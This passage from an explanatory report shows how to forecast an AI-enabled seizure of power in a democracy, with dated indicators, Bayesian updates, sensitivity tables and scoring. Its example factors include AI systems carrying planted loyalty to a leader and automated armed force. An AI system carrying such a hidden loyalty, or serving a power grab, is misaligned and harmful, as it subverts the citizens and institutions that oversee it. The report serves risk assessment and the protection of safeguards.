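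*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes an earlier and much smaller test, with results more favorable to language models. In a 2023 session, participants rated indicators without knowing who had written them, and on average they found those from a specially trained GPT-3.5 more informative than those from the people in the room. The raters judged in advance how informative the questions looked, whereas Dai and colleagues waited for the answers. For now it seems sensible to have a model draft a long list of indicators and people choose from it.

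### Dated indicators for the three factors

An indicator has to be as easy to settle as the outcome, so it needs a date, a threshold and a named source or judge, with a fallback in case the source stops publishing. Like a factor, it must not contain the outcome, which rules out "the president uses police robots to ignore a court".

The example's analyst might choose these three, all due by 31 December 2028:

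- **Lead:** on that day, one developer's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is at least 14 points above any other developer's.
- **Automated force:** the army or police have put into service at least 100 armed machines that patrol without a human operator for each one.
- **Unchecked loyalty:** a leading developer has supplied its strongest system to the government without letting any outside evaluator test it first.

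None of these indicators settles whether its factor will hold by 2036. A hundred machines are far short of a third of the army and police, but a country is more likely to have them by 2028 if it is on course to reach a third. The analyst therefore judges how likely each indicator is if its factor will hold and if it won't.

| Indicator for | Chance of "yes" if the factor will hold | Chance of "yes" if it won't | Total after "yes" | Total after "no" | Expected squared shift |
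|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.14 |
| Automated force | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.7% | 1.1% | 0.43 |
| Unchecked loyalty | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.30 |

The armed machines indicator is only a quarter as valuable as knowing the outcome of Automated force with certainty (0.43 against 1.73). But it gives a result eight years before the end of the period, when a government can still act on it.

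A warning event can also raise or lower the estimated risk. In the extinction study, experts thought extinction more likely after the "administrative disempowerment" event. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why, since such a warning might frighten governments into reducing the risk. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had judged each question, and that these experts may have expected a weak response to that kind of harm. In a separate project, a similar group had expected warning events that killed many people to lower the risk. If police exposed a planted loyalty in the example country, the discovery would be evidence of danger, but it might also lead the legislature to make audits compulsory. The analyst should write down which effect she expects to be larger before the event, because either direction will be easy to justify afterwards.

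### One update from start to finish

Suppose that by the end of 2028 the police have put 150 armed machines on patrol, so the indicator for Automated force is a "yes". The analyst had expected this with probability

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.20,

and Bayes' rule gives the new probability of Automated force:

(0.20 × 0.60) / 0.20 = 0.60.

The probability of Automated force has tripled from 0.20 to 0.60, and the probability of its absence has halved from 0.80 to 0.40. She therefore multiplies the probabilities of the four scenarios with Automated force by 3 and those of the other four by 0.5. This assumes that the machines are evidence about Lead, Unchecked loyalty or a seizure only because they are evidence about Automated force.

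| | Lead | Automated force | Unchecked loyalty | Before | After | Chance of a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.056 | 0.168 | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | 0.034 | 0.102 | 2.5% |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 0.064 | 0.032 | 2.5% |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | 0.146 | 0.073 | 0.8% |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | 0.044 | 0.132 | 2.5% |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | 0.066 | 0.198 | 0.8% |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | 0.086 | 0.043 | 0.8% |
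| 8 | No | No | No | 0.504 | 0.252 | 0.5% |
| Total | | | | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.4% before, 2.7% after |

The news about police machines also changes the probabilities of the other two factors. The probability of Lead, summed over the four scenarios that include it, has risen from 0.30 to 0.375. Unchecked loyalty has risen more, from 0.25 to 0.375, because its link with Automated force is stronger. An analyst who updated only Automated force and left the others at 0.30 and 0.25 would contradict her own matrix.

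She also has to allow for the two of the ten years that have passed without a seizure. At a constant yearly rate, the chance for the remaining eight would be about 2.2% instead of 2.7%. The reduction should probably be smaller, because the dangerous conditions are more likely to arise late in the period.

Suppose the indicator for Unchecked loyalty is also a "yes". Reweighting all eight scenarios for both results gives 4.5%, again before any allowance for time. Adding the two separate increases to 1.4% gives 3.8%, which is too low, and multiplying 1.4% by the two proportional increases gives 4.8%, which is too high.

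McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters directly for the probability of each of the sixteen combinations of four indicators, and for the probability of extinction in each. The group's estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times its current level if all four events happened, and 0.3 times if none did. By the time they gave these answers, two of the seven had raised their overall estimates about fourfold since the main survey. McCaslin and colleagues say that either recent events or thinking through scenarios may explain this.

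### What a report has to contain

A report that gives the 1.4% must also include the definition of the outcome, the period, the country and the date of the last update. It must list every input with its range and state how the conditions depend on each other, including the rule used to fill in what the pairwise judgements left unspecified.

The report should also name the judgement that affects the total most. To find it, the analyst varies one input at a time. When she varies the probability that a factor holds, she doesn't change the forecasts for the cases where it holds and where it doesn't.

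| Judgement | Range | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| Historical rate per decade | 0.1% to 2.7% | 1.0% to 3.5% |
| Probability of Unchecked loyalty | 0.05 to 0.55 | 0.8% to 2.3% |
| Probability of Automated force | 0.06 to 0.42 | 0.9% to 2.1% |
| Probability of Lead | 0.15 to 0.60 | 1.0% to 2.1% |
| Chance of a seizure if all three conditions hold | 5% to 20% | 1.1% to 2.0% |
| Probability of all three, given the pairwise judgements | 0 to 0.09 | 1.2% to 1.6% |

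The historical rate comes first, partly because its range extends to the statistical limit for old democracies. News before 2028 is unlikely to narrow that range much, so the historical rate is not among the indicators.

The report should also include disagreements among forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about existential catastrophe from AI to work on their differences for eight weeks. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. One of the best indicators they found for 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. An average of the two groups would have described almost nobody's view, and it would have been wrong to promise that events would soon settle the disagreement.

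Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. That is reasonable if the peers have learned something new, but a panel whose members copy one another can become confident without new evidence. Members should therefore submit their estimates before they see anyone else's.

A summary for the example might read:

> We estimate a 1.4% probability of a seizure of power, as the annex defines it, between 2027 and 2036, or about 14 in 1,000 countries like this one. Changing one judgement at a time gives figures from 0.8% to 3.5%, and the choice of past cases has the largest effect. We assume that each condition makes the others more likely. One member of the panel puts the figure at 0.5%, because she doubts that these conditions matter in an established democracy.

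### What forecasters can score soon

The panel can score its forecasts for the indicators at the end of 2028. A common method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.20 for the armed machines scores 0.64 if they appear and 0.04 if they don't. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so a panel needs dozens of such questions.

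The total probability itself is almost impossible to score. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a seizure within ten years at 1.4%, another puts it at 0.5%, and no seizure takes place. The first gave that outcome a probability of 98.6% and the second 99.5%, so the result barely favours the second. Even a hundred such countries with independent outcomes might not decide between them, because the probability of no seizure in any of them would be 0.24 on the first estimate and 0.61 on the second.

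Good scores on the indicators would not show that the total is right either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. Accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with participants' views on the long-term risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other a continuing trend. The group's median forecast was more accurate than its typical member's. A panel on seizures of power should therefore publish its median forecast for each indicator and compare it with the same two rules.

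On four AI questions in that tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress. If a panel's first answers also underestimate progress, the panel has a reason to raise its probability that machines will be able to do soldiers' work, though the politics of using them is a separate judgement.

The panel can also check whether its members update as they said they would. The analyst wrote in advance that if the armed machines appeared, her total would be 2.7%, before the allowance for time. If they appear and she then gives 1.5%, either she has learned something else, which she should report, or she never believed her conditional forecast.

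### When the forecast reaches the people it describes

A forecast of a seizure of power can change the risk it estimates, because it reaches people who can cause or prevent a seizure. No study measures how large this effect is, so this paragraph relies on reasoning alone. If a government responds to the 1.4% forecast by keeping people in command of its police and opening its AI to auditors, the risk may fall. The forecast would then look too high, even though it had helped reduce the risk. To avoid this confusion, the analyst can publish two figures, one that assumes present policy continues and one that includes the response she expects.

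Publication could also raise the risk. Coups depend partly on what soldiers believe other soldiers will do, so a widely reported estimate of a coup's chance of success might persuade some of them that resistance is hopeless. A president could cite a high figure as a reason for emergency powers. The LSE student project on coup risk advises investors to watch whether a government can still pay its military, and a high published risk could make those wages harder to pay by driving lenders away.

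These dangers are greater for some parts of a report than for others. A total and its range give a plotter little help, but a detailed account of which safeguard fails first could help a good deal, so the analyst might show that account only to the people responsible for the safeguards.

The people whom indicators measure can work around them. A police force that knows the threshold is 100 machines can buy 99, and a developer can hide its lead by keeping its best model unreleased. Keeping the thresholds secret would prevent this, but outsiders could not check the forecaster. One compromise is to publish most of the indicators and give a dated, sealed copy of the rest to an independent body, which opens it when the answers are due.
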